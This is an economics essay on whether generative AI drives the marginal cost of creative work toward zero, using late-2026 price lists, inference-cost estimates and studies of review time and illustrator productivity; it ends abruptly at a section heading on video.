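# The Marginal Cost of AI-Generated Content and the Value of Creative Work

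## What marginal cost means for a creative work

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of something, excluding what the producer has already spent. Competition tends to push a product's price towards its marginal cost, which matters to people who earn a living by writing, drawing or composing. Since 2022, writers on technology and business have argued that generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video from a written request, brings the cost of making such things close to zero. The result is often called "zero marginal cost content". To judge whether the price of creative work will fall in this way, one must first decide whether the unit is one more copy of a novel or one more novel.

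### Fixed, average and marginal cost

Before anyone can buy a copy of a novel, an author spends a year or more writing it, and a publisher pays people to edit and typeset it. *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law* (Landes and Posner, 1989) calls the total cost of this work the "cost of expression". It is also known as first-copy cost, and it is a fixed cost because it stays the same however many copies the publisher sells. The marginal cost is the cost of printing, binding and shipping one more copy.

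Average cost spreads everything over the copies:

average cost = (first-copy cost ÷ number of copies) + marginal cost of a copy

Suppose the first copy of a novel costs $40,000 to produce, each additional printed copy costs $3, and each additional e-book costs effectively zero. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Copies | Average cost, printed | Average cost, e-book |
|---|---|---|
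| 1,000 | $43.00 | $40.00 |
| 10,000 | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| 100,000 | $3.40 | $0.40 |

In every row, the marginal cost is $3 for the printed book and zero for the e-book. Average cost falls towards marginal cost but never reaches it. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure* (2001), the economist Hal Varian observed that textbooks often assume a constant fixed cost and zero marginal cost. He noted that this assumption rarely fits physical products, because factories run into capacity limits, but that it normally holds for information goods.

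### Copying a work and making a new one

The marginal cost of a novel depends on whether the unit is a copy or a new work. The author's year of writing is a fixed cost of making copies, but it is the marginal cost of producing a new novel, where the fixed costs are whatever came before, such as the author's education or the publisher's office. Both usages are correct, and "zero marginal cost content" can refer to either. However, the cost of a copy and the cost of a new work fell at different times and for different reasons.

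The cost of copying a work fell before the cost of creating one. Ben Thompson traces this history in *DALL-E, the Metaverse, and Zero Marginal Content*, an article in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. When scribes copied books by hand, every copy took about as much labour as the one before. With the printing press, most of the expense came upfront, in the press itself and the setting of type, so printers did best by selling as many copies of one book as they could. The internet then removed most of the remaining cost of copying, since sending a file to one more reader costs effectively nothing. *Digital Economics*, Goldfarb and Tucker's review of research on the subject, lists five costs that digital technology reduced (search, replication, transportation, tracking and verification), but does not include the cost of creating a work.

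The cost of bringing a creative work to market had already fallen somewhat before generative AI. According to *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024), an album once cost roughly a million dollars to bring to market, whereas a musician can now record on a phone and distribute through a streaming service for very little. The paper connects these savings with the sharp rise in new books, songs, films and television programmes in the first decades of this century. Somebody still had to write and sing the song, however, and generative AI reduces that remaining labour.

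Producing work with a generative model involves three kinds of cost. Training the model is a large fixed cost that the developer incurs once. The marginal cost of a draft is its generation cost, which is the cost of running the model once to produce it. Copying the result costs almost nothing, as it did before generative models. A draft becomes a finished work only after somebody selects it, corrects it and clears it for its purpose. The first-copy cost of a finished work therefore includes the generation cost of every draft, including the rejected ones, plus whatever people spend on selection and correction.

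Thompson illustrated *The AI Unbundling*, a September 2022 Stratechery article, with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. He asked for a door slightly open with light flooding through the crack and got a door with a flood of water. His newspaper boy was missing several limbs, and the bicycle had no handlebar. He used the pictures anyway because they conveyed the idea. He described them as free, adding in a footnote that he paid Midjourney $600 a year. Each additional picture cost him no money, but his average cost depended on how many he made. At 600 pictures a year, it would have been a dollar each. The pictures were good enough for a newsletter, but a publisher of children's books would have had to pay someone to correct them.

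### Why price moves towards marginal cost, and what holds it above

Suppose two shops can both sell the same novel as an e-book, and each charges $5. If one drops its price to $4.90, it takes the other's customers, and the other then has a reason to go to $4.80. Each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price falls to the cost of delivering one more file. The cost of writing the novel doesn't change this, because the shops cannot recover that money by refusing a sale. Thompson makes the same point about physical goods in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (2026). The owner of a $1,000 factory whose widgets cost $10 each to make will keep making them at any price above $10, even at an overall loss, but might not build a second factory.

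Landes and Posner argue that without copyright, authors and publishers would probably not produce a new book, because they would foresee that anyone could buy it and sell copies, driving the price down to the cost of copying. Uncertainty adds to the problem because publishers pay for a book before they know whether it will sell. Their successes have to cover their failures, while a copier can wait and copy only the successes.

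Copyright keeps the price of a work above marginal cost by giving one party the exclusive right to sell copies. As a result, some readers go without a book that they value at more than a copy costs. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe that loss as a tradeoff for keeping an incentive to create. Distinctiveness also keeps prices up, with or without legal protection. Landes and Posner treat books as good but imperfect substitutes, so a publisher who raises a price loses only some buyers. They add that even an accurate copy of a famous artist's painting may not affect the price of the original.

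Generative AI affects the distinctiveness of works more than it affects copying. Copyright forbids copying but lets others create competing works independently, so a lower first-copy cost brings in more rivals even if nobody copies anything. The e-book shows how this can lower prices even though the marginal cost of a copy was already zero. At $5 a copy, ignoring the retailer's share, the publisher needs 8,000 sales to recover a first-copy cost of $40,000. If that cost falls to $4,000, 800 sales are enough, and many books that were not worth publishing become worth publishing. The publisher could also break even by selling 8,000 copies at 50 cents each. In Landes and Posner's account, new works keep arriving until the last one just covers its cost of expression, and the more works there are, the lower the demand for each. Competition between distinct works therefore pulls price towards average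 cost, and price falls to marginal cost only when the competing works are identical or nearly identical.

Commissioned work is more exposed to competition from AI. A company that orders a logo pays for a new work to be made, so the marginal cost is the whole first-copy cost, and the cost of copying hardly matters. If the company will accept a logo from a model, the designer competes with a supplier whose first-copy cost may be a small fraction of the designer's own. A novelist with loyal readers is better protected, at least while those readers do not see another novel as a substitute.

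### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes when buyers can use one in place of the other, so a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other. A good is a complement to another if it becomes more valuable when the other becomes cheaper or more plentiful. Varian's examples are goods that are useless apart, such as computer hardware and software. Doug Shapiro's essay on the media business, *What If All Media is Marketing?*, uses the example of hot dogs and buns. If hot dogs get cheaper, people want more buns, and bun sellers can charge more.

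The owner of a complement can gain much only if it is scarce, so the example depends on buns being hard to come by. If anyone can bake them, competition among bakers brings their price back down to cost, and the benefit of cheap hot dogs goes to the people eating them.

A creative worker can sell substitutes for a model's output, complements to it, or both. An image model is a substitute for an illustrator's drawings. The illustrator may also sell human direction, which means deciding what to make, choosing among drafts and deciding when to stop. Human direction is a complement to the model if a client with a thousand cheap drafts needs it more than a client with three expensive ones. It stops being scarce if a model can choose as well as the illustrator.

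### Where the claim comes from

Thompson's article on DALL-E appeared in April 2022, the week after OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. He wrote that such models "create text and images for zero marginal cost", but gave no figure for the cost of a picture. He was thinking mainly of virtual worlds. Games had grown expensive because artists had to draw everything in them, while social media was cheap because its users supplied the content. He expected software to supply content made to order for each person.

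His September article distinguishes more sharply between copying a work and making one. It divides the spread of an idea into creation, substantiation (turning the idea into an actual text or image), duplication, distribution and consumption. The printing press made duplication cheap, and the internet did the same for distribution. According to the article, AI separates having an idea from carrying it out.

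At about the same time, *When Creation Goes To Zero*, an essay in the business publication Every, made the broadest version of the claim. It argued that the internet had pushed distribution costs to zero and that AI would do the same to the cost of creating anything with a digital component. A company creates things, finds customers and distributes to them, so only finding customers would remain to compete on. The essay relied on demonstrations of new tools and had no cost data. It also guessed that 99% of the disruption would come from people working alongside AI and only a small remainder from outright replacement, which seems inconsistent with a creation cost of zero.

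Investors, who had a financial stake in the idea, took it up quickly. *Generative AI* (2022), by the venture capital firm Sequoia, called a marginal cost of creation near zero "the dream" and noted that people were then using the outputs as prototypes and first drafts. *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* (Casado and Wang, 2023), written for the venture capital firm a16z, compared a tenth of a cent of computing for an image with at least $100 for a designer, a ratio of 100,000 to one. That ratio compares the cost of generating one draft with the price of a finished job. It would hold for a buyer who takes the first image, but it shrinks with every hour somebody spends choosing or correcting.

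Shapiro's essay extends the argument from costs to profits. He reasons that when production gets cheap, new suppliers enter the market, buyers become more sensitive to price because they have many alternatives, prices fall towards marginal cost, and all the value moves to complements that are still scarce. Content then becomes advertising for something else. His best example is recorded music. He estimates that Taylor Swift earned around $300 million from recordings in a year, while her Eras Tour took in more than $2 billion over almost two years. His example of the YouTube star MrBeast is weaker than it looks. MrBeast reportedly lost $80 million on media in a year and made a $20 million profit on chocolate, which covered only a quarter of the loss.

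Most of this evidence comes from the years when copying and distribution became cheap, and Shapiro says that the music figures predate any real effect from generative AI. It is reasonable to infer that cheap creation will follow the same pattern, but "all the value" is an overstatement, because price falls to marginal cost only where works are close substitutes. Shapiro makes exceptions for major sports rights, the largest franchises and the biggest stars, and says that nobody yet knows whether creation costs will go to zero.

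Thompson has since qualified the word "zero" for a different reason. In his 2026 article, he still regards the marginal cost of running a model as minor, because the chips cost far more than their electricity and their owners will use them anyway. But chips are scarce, and a chip that is serving one customer cannot serve another at the same time. This opportunity cost can keep the price of a draft well above the cost of the electricity used to produce it.

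These writers agree that creation is getting cheaper but differ over what stays scarce. Every points to access to customers, and Shapiro points to concerts, merchandise and fan communities. In September 2022, Thompson expected highly distinctive creators to gain by using the tools to try out more ideas, and other creators to compete for attention with suppliers whose costs were near zero. He also expected more good work, and an even larger increase in work that was not so good.

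There are two rival predictions about what happens when drafts cost almost nothing. One is that human direction becomes more valuable, because someone still has to decide what to make and which draft to keep. The other is that the abundance of works lowers their average quality and divides attention among so many that most, including good ones, earn less.

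## What it costs to generate one more text, image, song or video

Both predictions assume that a draft costs almost nothing. In December 2026, a short article from a cheap text model costs the user 0.05 cents, a song costs 8 cents, and a minute of high-quality video costs $24. A person would charge far more for any of them, but the video costs almost 50,000 times as much as the article.

### What a model uses up when it runs

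A text model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and it writes them one at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates the cost of running Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The weights fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs almost a millisecond to read them once. Reading them 1,000 times for a 1,000-token answer therefore takes most of a second, whether the rack is serving one user or several hundred.

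An answer is cheap because the system reads the model's weights once to produce a token for every user in a batch, so the cost per user falls as more users join. In Epoch AI's simplified model, the gain stops at around 870 simultaneous users, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Long texts are expensive because the system stores a record of each user's text so far, which takes up memory, and because they require more arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each included 128,000. A page near the end of a novel can therefore cost many times as much as a short email if the model has to process the whole book first.

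Electricity is a small part of the expense. Epoch AI estimates that one rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second, after adjusting for hardware inefficiencies. If the rack and its cooling draw 130 kilowatts, a 1,000-token text uses about 0.09 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for half a minute. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 100,000 such texts costs less than a dollar. This assumes a fully busy rack and short inputs. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same text would use roughly 40 times as much electricity.

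Many image and video models start from random noise and refine the whole picture over a series of passes, so the computation needed grows with the number of pixels and, for video, the number of frames.

### List prices in late 2026

The prices below come from pages published by Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Claude Fable 5.2*). GPT-6 Luna's price comes from OpenAI's earlier list for the GPT-6 models. Text prices are for output, and video prices include sound.

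| Medium | Model | List price | Cost of a typical draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.50 per million tokens | 0.05 cents for 750 words |
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $20 per million tokens | 2 cents for 750 words |
| Text | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $40 per million tokens | 4 cents for 750 words |
| Text | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $40 per million tokens | 4 cents for 750 words |
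| Image | Nano Banana 2.1 (Google) | $30 per million tokens | 3.4 cents at 1 megapixel, 11.3 cents at 16 |
| Image | Nano Banana Pro (Google) | $120 per million tokens | 13.4 cents at 1 megapixel, 24 cents at 16 |
| Music | Lyria 3 (Google) | 4 cents per clip | 4 cents for 30 seconds |
| Music | Lyria 3 Pro (Google) | 8 cents per song | 8 cents for a full song |
| Video | Veo 3.1 Lite (Google) | 5 cents per second at 720p | $3 a minute |
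| Video | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | $12 per million tokens | $4.17 a minute at 720p |
| Video | Veo 3.1 (Google) | 40 cents per second at 1080p | $24 a minute |

Text providers also charge for input, at a fifth of the output price for all four text models here. Input is cheaper because the chips can process all of it in parallel but must produce output one token at a time. Google's output price covers "response and reasoning", so the user also pays for the intermediate text the model writes while working out its answer.

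Google bills for generated images and video by the token, and the token count rises with resolution and length. A Nano Banana 2.1 image counts as 1,120 tokens at about one megapixel and 3,780 at about sixteen, so the larger image costs about 3.4 times as much. A second of Omni video counts as 1,931 tokens (about 2 cents) at 360p, 5,792 (about 7 cents) at 720p and 17,376 (about 21 cents) at 4K. Doubling the length doubles the price. These billing rules may only loosely reflect the underlying computing, but they give users a reason to test ideas in short, low-resolution versions.

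The price of an image also sets a loose upper limit on the energy used to make it. If Google isn't selling at a loss, the electricity for a 3.4-cent image costs less than 3.4 cents, which would buy about a third of a kilowatt-hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. By the same reasoning, a second of Omni video at 720p uses less than 0.7 kilowatt-hours. The true figures are probably far lower, since the price must also cover the chips.

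A designer who charges $100 costs about 3,000 times as much as a 3.4-cent image. Casado and Wang's ratio was 100,000 to one, partly because they counted the cost of computing, while 3.4 cents is the price charged for the image.

### Drafting a novel

A 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 output tokens. If a model could write it from a single short request, the draft would cost 6 cents with GPT-6 Luna and $4.80 with Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model.

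A more careful process costs more. Suppose a writer asks for ten outlines of 5,000 tokens each and picks one. The model then writes the book as 30 chapters of 4,000 tokens and rewrites it twice. It reads all the earlier chapters before drafting each new one, and the whole manuscript before rewriting each chapter, to keep the story consistent. The reading for the first draft grows from 4,000 tokens before chapter 2 to 116,000 before chapter 30, for a total of 1.74 million. The two rewrites add 60 readings of the full 120,000 tokens. Suppose also that the model produces one token of reasoning for every token of visible text.

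| Step | Output tokens | Input tokens | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten outlines | 50,000 | negligible | $0.025 | $2.00 |
| First draft | 120,000 | 1,740,000 | $0.234 | $18.72 |
| Two rewrites | 240,000 | 7,200,000 | $0.840 | $67.20 |
| Reasoning | 410,000 | none | $0.205 | $16.40 |
| Total | 820,000 | 8,940,000 | $1.304 | $104.32 |

The total is more than 20 times the cost of the single draft, and more than two-thirds of it pays for rereading. Providers offer a discount on rereading. Anthropic charges $0.20 instead of $8 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed and kept. If all the rereading qualified, the Fable novel would cost about $35, plus any charge for storing the text.

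Even $104 is only about 0.26% of the $40,000 first-copy cost in the earlier example of a novel, so generation costs would hardly affect a publisher's decision, although the $104 excludes the time needed to read three versions of the book. Someone uploading a thousand novels would have a strong reason to use the cheaper model, because generating them would cost $104,320 with Fable and $1,304 with Luna.

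### What the user pays and what the provider spends

These are the prices developers pay to build models into their own software. Most other people use a subscription or a free service, so another draft costs them nothing until they reach a limit. Epoch AI notes that the main subscriptions have mostly kept the same nominal price, such as $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus, while companies have added expensive tiers such as the $200 ChatGPT Pro. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, $20 would buy 500,000 output tokens, or about four plain drafts of the novel. A subscriber has no financial reason to stop at four, but each further draft still uses the provider's chips.

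The provider controls that expense by limiting use. When OpenAI cut the prices of two models in July 2026, it left its subscription prices and quotas unchanged but made those models use up less of the quota. Subscribers therefore got more drafts for the same fee. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has reduced its quotas during busy hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times.

In August 2026, Google let developers use several of its text models for free, within limits, and in return used their content to improve its products. It offered no free tier for generating images, songs or video on the same platform. This suggests that Google considers an extra text, but not an extra video, too cheap to charge for.

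List prices may be higher or lower than the provider's costs. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a 50% gross margin on its GPT models, whereas the developer of Kimi K2.6 sells access close to cost. If a 50% margin applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same output price as Fable, the $4.80 draft would cost OpenAI about $2.40. On the other hand, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argued in March that AI companies were holding prices down to win users, as Amazon and Uber had done, and would raise them before going public. It quoted May Habib, head of the AI company Writer, who expected companies to raise prices "because they have to".

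Both accounts could be right. A company can earn a margin on each token it sells to developers while losing money on its heaviest subscribers, and it can make an overall loss after paying for research and training. A buyer can use the margin to judge whether the current price can last. Overall profit is a weaker guide to the marginal cost of a draft, because it also includes the fixed cost of training.

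### How prices moved in 2025 and 2026

The price of a token and the price of a given level of ability have fallen at very different rates. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. It also reports a roughly 600-fold fall in prices between 2020 and 2026. A price that halves every 1.10 years falls only about 44-fold in six years, so the larger figure probably also reflects new, cheaper kinds of model.

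The price of a given level of ability has fallen faster. An early Epoch AI study tracked the price of matching leading models' scores on six tests and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes that study as less than ideal evidence, because it left out models that reason at length and developers may have tuned cheap models to do well on the tests. The newer estimate is a fall of "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

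In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to get the same result. Each token had a higher price, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Mathematics problems have right answers, so a program can check whether a cheaper model does equally well. Nobody has a comparable measure for the quality of a short story, and the cost of creative writing could be falling at a different rate.

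Better chips explain only part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023. For a 5-fold fall in a year, other improvements must together contribute a factor of more than 3. Those improvements are smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software, and models that need fewer tokens for the same work.

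Prices depend on competition as well as cost. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest current model, and a 20% cut for the mid-range Terra. It attributed the cuts to efficiency, but the specific savings it described were smaller than Luna's price cut: a 20% reduction in the cost of serving a model and a 15% gain in the efficiency of producing tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Any company with chips can sell access to such a model, so its price tends to settle near the cost of running it.

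OpenAI's best model has become more expensive, though also better. In July 2026, the company's most powerful model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $30 per million output tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-6 Astra later launched at $50, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40. Over the same period, the price of OpenAI's cheapest model, Luna, fell from $6 to 50 cents. The best model cost 5 times as much as the cheapest in July and now costs 80 times as much.

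Other increases come from the end of introductory offers. Google doubled the output prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon from $10 to $20 on December 1, and will raise that of the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash from $3.75 to $7.50 in January 2027. Axios's warning in March was therefore partly right, since some prices have risen, but Anthropic's leading model became 20% cheaper with Fable 5.2, and cheap text has become much cheaper.

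Google's image prices have barely changed, though quality has improved. A one-megapixel image costs 3.9 cents with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 3.4 cents with Nano Banana 2.1. The much older Imagen 2 is listed at 2 cents. The price of Google's top video models has also held steady, at 40 cents a second for both Veo 3 and Veo 3.1, but cheaper versions are now available. A second of silent 720p video costs 50 cents with the older Veo 2 and 3 cents with Veo 3.1 Lite.

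### Sora and the opportunity cost of chips

Sora was both OpenAI's video model and a TikTok-like social app that showed the videos people made with it. OpenAI gave it up in March 2026. According to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), it did so because Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* later described the closure as part of a wider cut to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity, and said OpenAI had dropped the model as well as the app. OpenAI's late-2026 price list contains no video model. Google and Elon Musk's xAI continued with theirs.

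The opportunity cost that Thompson described was a larger expense than electricity, which alone would not explain closing Sora to save computing power. If the owner of the rack that produces 400,000 tokens a second can sell them at Kimi K2.6's price of $4 per million, the rack earns $1.60 a second from text. Suppose a short video occupies the whole rack for ten seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration. The electricity costs less than 4 cents on the earlier assumptions about power, but the owner gives up $16 of text sales. The video has to bring in more than $16, through payments or advertising, to be worth making.

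If the rack would otherwise be idle, the owner gives up nothing, and the video costs about 4 cents. The cost therefore depends on how busy the chips are and can change from hour to hour.

OpenAI charges more for faster output. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $24 if the customer can wait up to eight hours, $40 at the standard speed and $120 at the fastest. The fastest price will double to $240 in March 2027. Speed adds some cost because fewer users can share each reading of the weights. Customers who can wait are also cheaper to serve because OpenAI can do their work when nobody else needs the chips.

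It isn't certain how scarce chips are. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model of Kimi's size, depending on the length of the inputs, and that potential demand was between 200 million and 4 billion. These ranges overlap, so there may have been enough capacity for short requests and too little for long ones. But demand was growing faster, by about 10-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold for capacity. Epoch AI concluded that the largest models would probably become more expensive to use, while ordinary users moved to smaller ones that kept improving. OpenAI's price range has since widened, as that forecast implies.

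Opportunity cost also explains why Google could keep selling video after OpenAI had stopped. It depends on what else a company could do with its chips, and companies differ in how many chips they have and how many customers are waiting for other products. A company might also close a service and plan its return within the same year, as The Information reported of Sora, because new chips or a more efficient video model would reduce what the company gives up for each clip.

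### Where "near zero" holds

Whether a few cents per generation is negligible depends on the size of the audience. The cost of generating a published work is incurred once, however many people see it, but with the made-to-order content that Thompson expected, it is incurred again for each viewer.

Text has the marginal cost closest to zero. Generating a different 750-word story for each of a million readers would cost $500 in total with GPT-6 Luna, or $40,000 with a leading model. The cost of generating a single article, or even a novel, is too small to affect anyone's decision to write one. It becomes noticeable when a leading model reasons at length or processes long documents repeatedly.

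The cost of generating images and songs is "near zero" for anyone making only a few. The 30 illustrations for a picture book cost about a dollar with Nano Banana 2.1, and a 12-song album costs 96 cents with Lyria 3 Pro. Generating a separate picture for each of a million people would cost $34,000, and a separate song for each would cost $80,000. An advertiser might pay that, but a website that earns a fraction of a cent per visit could not.

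The marginal cost of video isn't near zero yet. A 90-minute film costs $270 to generate with Veo 3.1 Lite at 720p and $2,160 with Veo 3.1 at 1080p, and a filmmaker who keeps only one in every ten seconds generated pays ten times as much. Those sums are small for a film studio but large for a teenager. Even at the Lite price, a one-minute video costs $3, so making a different one for each of a million people, instead of one for them all to watch, would cost $3 million.

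## What it costs to turn drafts into a finished work

A magazine that needs an illustration can seldom print the first image a model generates. A simple formula gives the cost of getting from drafts to a finished work:

cost of a finished work = (g + r) ÷ p + f

Here g is the cost of generating a draft, r is the cost of a person's time to review it, and p is the chance that the reviewer accepts it. The last term, f, is the cost of editing, checking and clearing rights for the accepted draft. For a picture, clearing rights means making sure that it does not show a trademark, a protected character or a recognisable person who has not agreed to appear.

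Dividing by p accounts for the rejected drafts. If each draft has the same chance p of being accepted, regardless of what happened to earlier drafts, the reviewer will look at an average of 1/p drafts to get one that is accepted. Each draft costs g + r whether or not it is used.

### An illustration for $24

Suppose an image costs 5 cents to generate, and a reviewer who earns $40 an hour spends 30 seconds looking at it, which adds 33 cents. The reviewer accepts one image in ten, so each usable draft costs about $3.80. Half an hour of editing, checking and clearance adds $20, bringing the total to about $23.80. Generating the ten drafts accounts for 50 cents of that, or about 2%.

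These inputs are only assumptions, but the formula makes it easy to see which of them matter.

| Change | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23.83 | |
| Generation becomes free | $23.33 | 2% |
| Review takes 15 seconds instead of 30 | $22.17 | 7% |
| The reviewer accepts one draft in five | $21.92 | 8% |
| Editing, checking and clearance take 15 minutes | $13.83 | 42% |

Making generation free would barely reduce the cost of the illustration. A better model could reduce it more, by raising the acceptance rate p or by producing drafts that need less repair. A reviewer who accepts rougher drafts also raises p, but raises f as well, because those drafts need more fixing.

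The formula leaves out accepted drafts that never become finished works, so its estimate is too low. If one picture in five fails rights clearance after editing and the work must start again, the average cost per finished picture rises to $23.83 ÷ 0.8, or about $29.80.

### When another draft is worth trying

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used the same arithmetic to estimate how much money OpenAI's models could save on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Across 220 tasks, an expert took 404 minutes per task on average, at a cost of $361 in wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86. Generating the attempt with GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, 474 times less than the expert's wages.

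Reviewers preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time, and the paper counts those versions as accepted. An expert who kept trying until one was accepted would spend about ($0.76 + $86) ÷ 0.39, or $222. That makes the work 1.6 times cheaper instead of 474 times. The older GPT-4o cost only about 7 cents to run, but it won 12.5% of its comparisons, so using it this way would cost nearly $700, almost twice as much as having the expert do the task from the start.

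Repeated attempts save money only if p, the share of drafts that are usable, is higher than the cost of one attempt divided by the cost of doing the work by hand. For these tasks, the threshold is about 24%. For the illustration, it is about 0.5%, or one usable draft in 200, if an illustrator would charge $100 for the finished picture. Trial and error suits images because a person can reject one at a glance, but it does not suit novels because they take so long to read. Reading 90,000 words at 250 words a minute takes six hours and costs $240 at the same wage, more than twice the $104 it cost to generate a novel carefully with a leading model.

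The 39% is probably too low, even for GPT-5, because a draft can be usable without being better than an expert's. When other experts re-examined the losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". Newer models would also do better. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that having an expert review every draft limits how much a higher acceptance rate can help. Even if GPT-5's drafts were always acceptable, the 109 minutes of review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

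A worker can spend less time checking drafts if the model makes fewer mistakes. Lijo treats checking as a search in which a mistake, if there is one, takes five minutes to find on average. In his example, a mistake takes ten minutes to fix before publication and ten hours afterwards. To minimise the total time, the worker should check for about 12 minutes if one draft in ten contains a mistake, and for less than a minute if one in a hundred does. If fewer than about one in 118 does, checking is not worth the time. But to be 95% confident that the model is that good, the worker would first have to check 352 drafts and find no mistakes.

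A second model can do the checking instead, which makes r much smaller. Lijo tested a Claude model as a reviewer of short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model caught every error. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a mistake. A company that overestimates the accuracy of its drafts could therefore save on review but publish more errors. Figures are easier to check than pictures or stories because they are either right or wrong.

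### The illustrator experiment

In the $24 example, f is fixed at half an hour. In practice, an illustrator decides how long to keep working on a picture, and *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI changes that decision.

The researchers recruited 219 professional and student illustrators in China in August and September 2024. Each person made two illustrations of passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. A randomly chosen group of 168 made the first without AI and could use AI for the second. The other 51 worked without AI both times, so the researchers could account for practice and tiredness. The AI tool was Tiamat, a text-to-image model comparable to Midjourney and designed for Chinese speakers. Participants received 100 yuan and competed for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

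The participants recorded themselves working, and the researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Twelve professors and industry professionals rated the snapshots and finished pictures from 0 to 100. At least five of them rated each image, without knowing who had made it or whether that person had used AI. The researchers used these ratings to draw a quality curve, which shows the average quality of the pictures over time.

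The average picture made with AI scored 53 after 15 minutes, a level that took 60 minutes to reach without AI. After about an hour, another 15 minutes of work with AI brought no measurable improvement, while pictures made without it kept improving until around two hours. Among people who used the full 150 minutes, quality did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Access to AI reduced the average working time by 24 minutes. About a fifth of the people with access did not use it, so the reduction for actual users was probably closer to 30 minutes. Without AI, most people worked until the time limit. With AI, many still did, but another large group stopped at around 60 minutes, when quality levelled off. Participants were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and this was about equally true with and without AI. People with AI therefore seem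 to have decided when to stop in the same way as people without it, but their work stopped improving sooner.

Mean quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.25). With AI, 64% of people made a better picture than their first one and 36% made a worse one. Most of the people who did worse had also spent less time on their picture. Chen and colleagues conclude that for this 36%, the loss of motivation outweighed the direct benefit of the tool.

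That conclusion is too strong. A person's scores vary from one picture to the next even without AI. In the group that never used it, the correlation between the first and second scores was only 0.43. If AI had no effect, about half of the participants would be expected to do worse the second time. Some of the 36% may have done worse because of AI, but the experiment cannot show how many. The evidence that the curve flattens is stronger, because the flattening appears both among people who stopped early on their first picture and among people who worked longer.

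The participants were also younger and less experienced than "professional" might suggest. Their average age was 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design. They had no client who could ask for revisions. A client with higher standards might keep an illustrator working on the flat part of the curve, where AI saves little or no time.

How much AI saves therefore depends on the quality the buyer wants. At $40 an hour, a buyer who is satisfied with a score of 53 pays $10 for 15 minutes of work instead of $40 for an hour. A buyer who wants the best picture an illustrator can make in 150 minutes pays $100 with or without AI. The people who stopped at an hour worked twice as long as the half hour in the earlier example. If f is a full hour, the illustration costs about $44, of which generation is only 1%.

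### Newer measurements of time saved

Tiamat was a 2024 tool, and newer ones may have a different quality curve. If an illustrator can tell a model to change only the hand in a picture, the later stages of the work should go faster. Google Cloud now promotes its Gemini Omni Flash video model for editing as well as generation.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives more recent figures on time saved, but they are less suited to creative work because the tasks were not specifically creative. Experts saved 23% of their time when they used AI, with an uncertainty range from a 5% loss to a 46% gain. An AI system working alone took 87% less time than an expert without AI, so most of the time in the assisted work came from the person's involvement.

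The film industry reports larger savings. According to Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026), an AI micro-drama, a short serial for phones, takes less than five days to make, compared with 15 to 30 days for live action, and costs about a tenth as much. These are estimates of production time and cost, and no blind ratings show whether the AI dramas are as good.

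In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased developers' saved code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%.

### Video, where generation is a larger share

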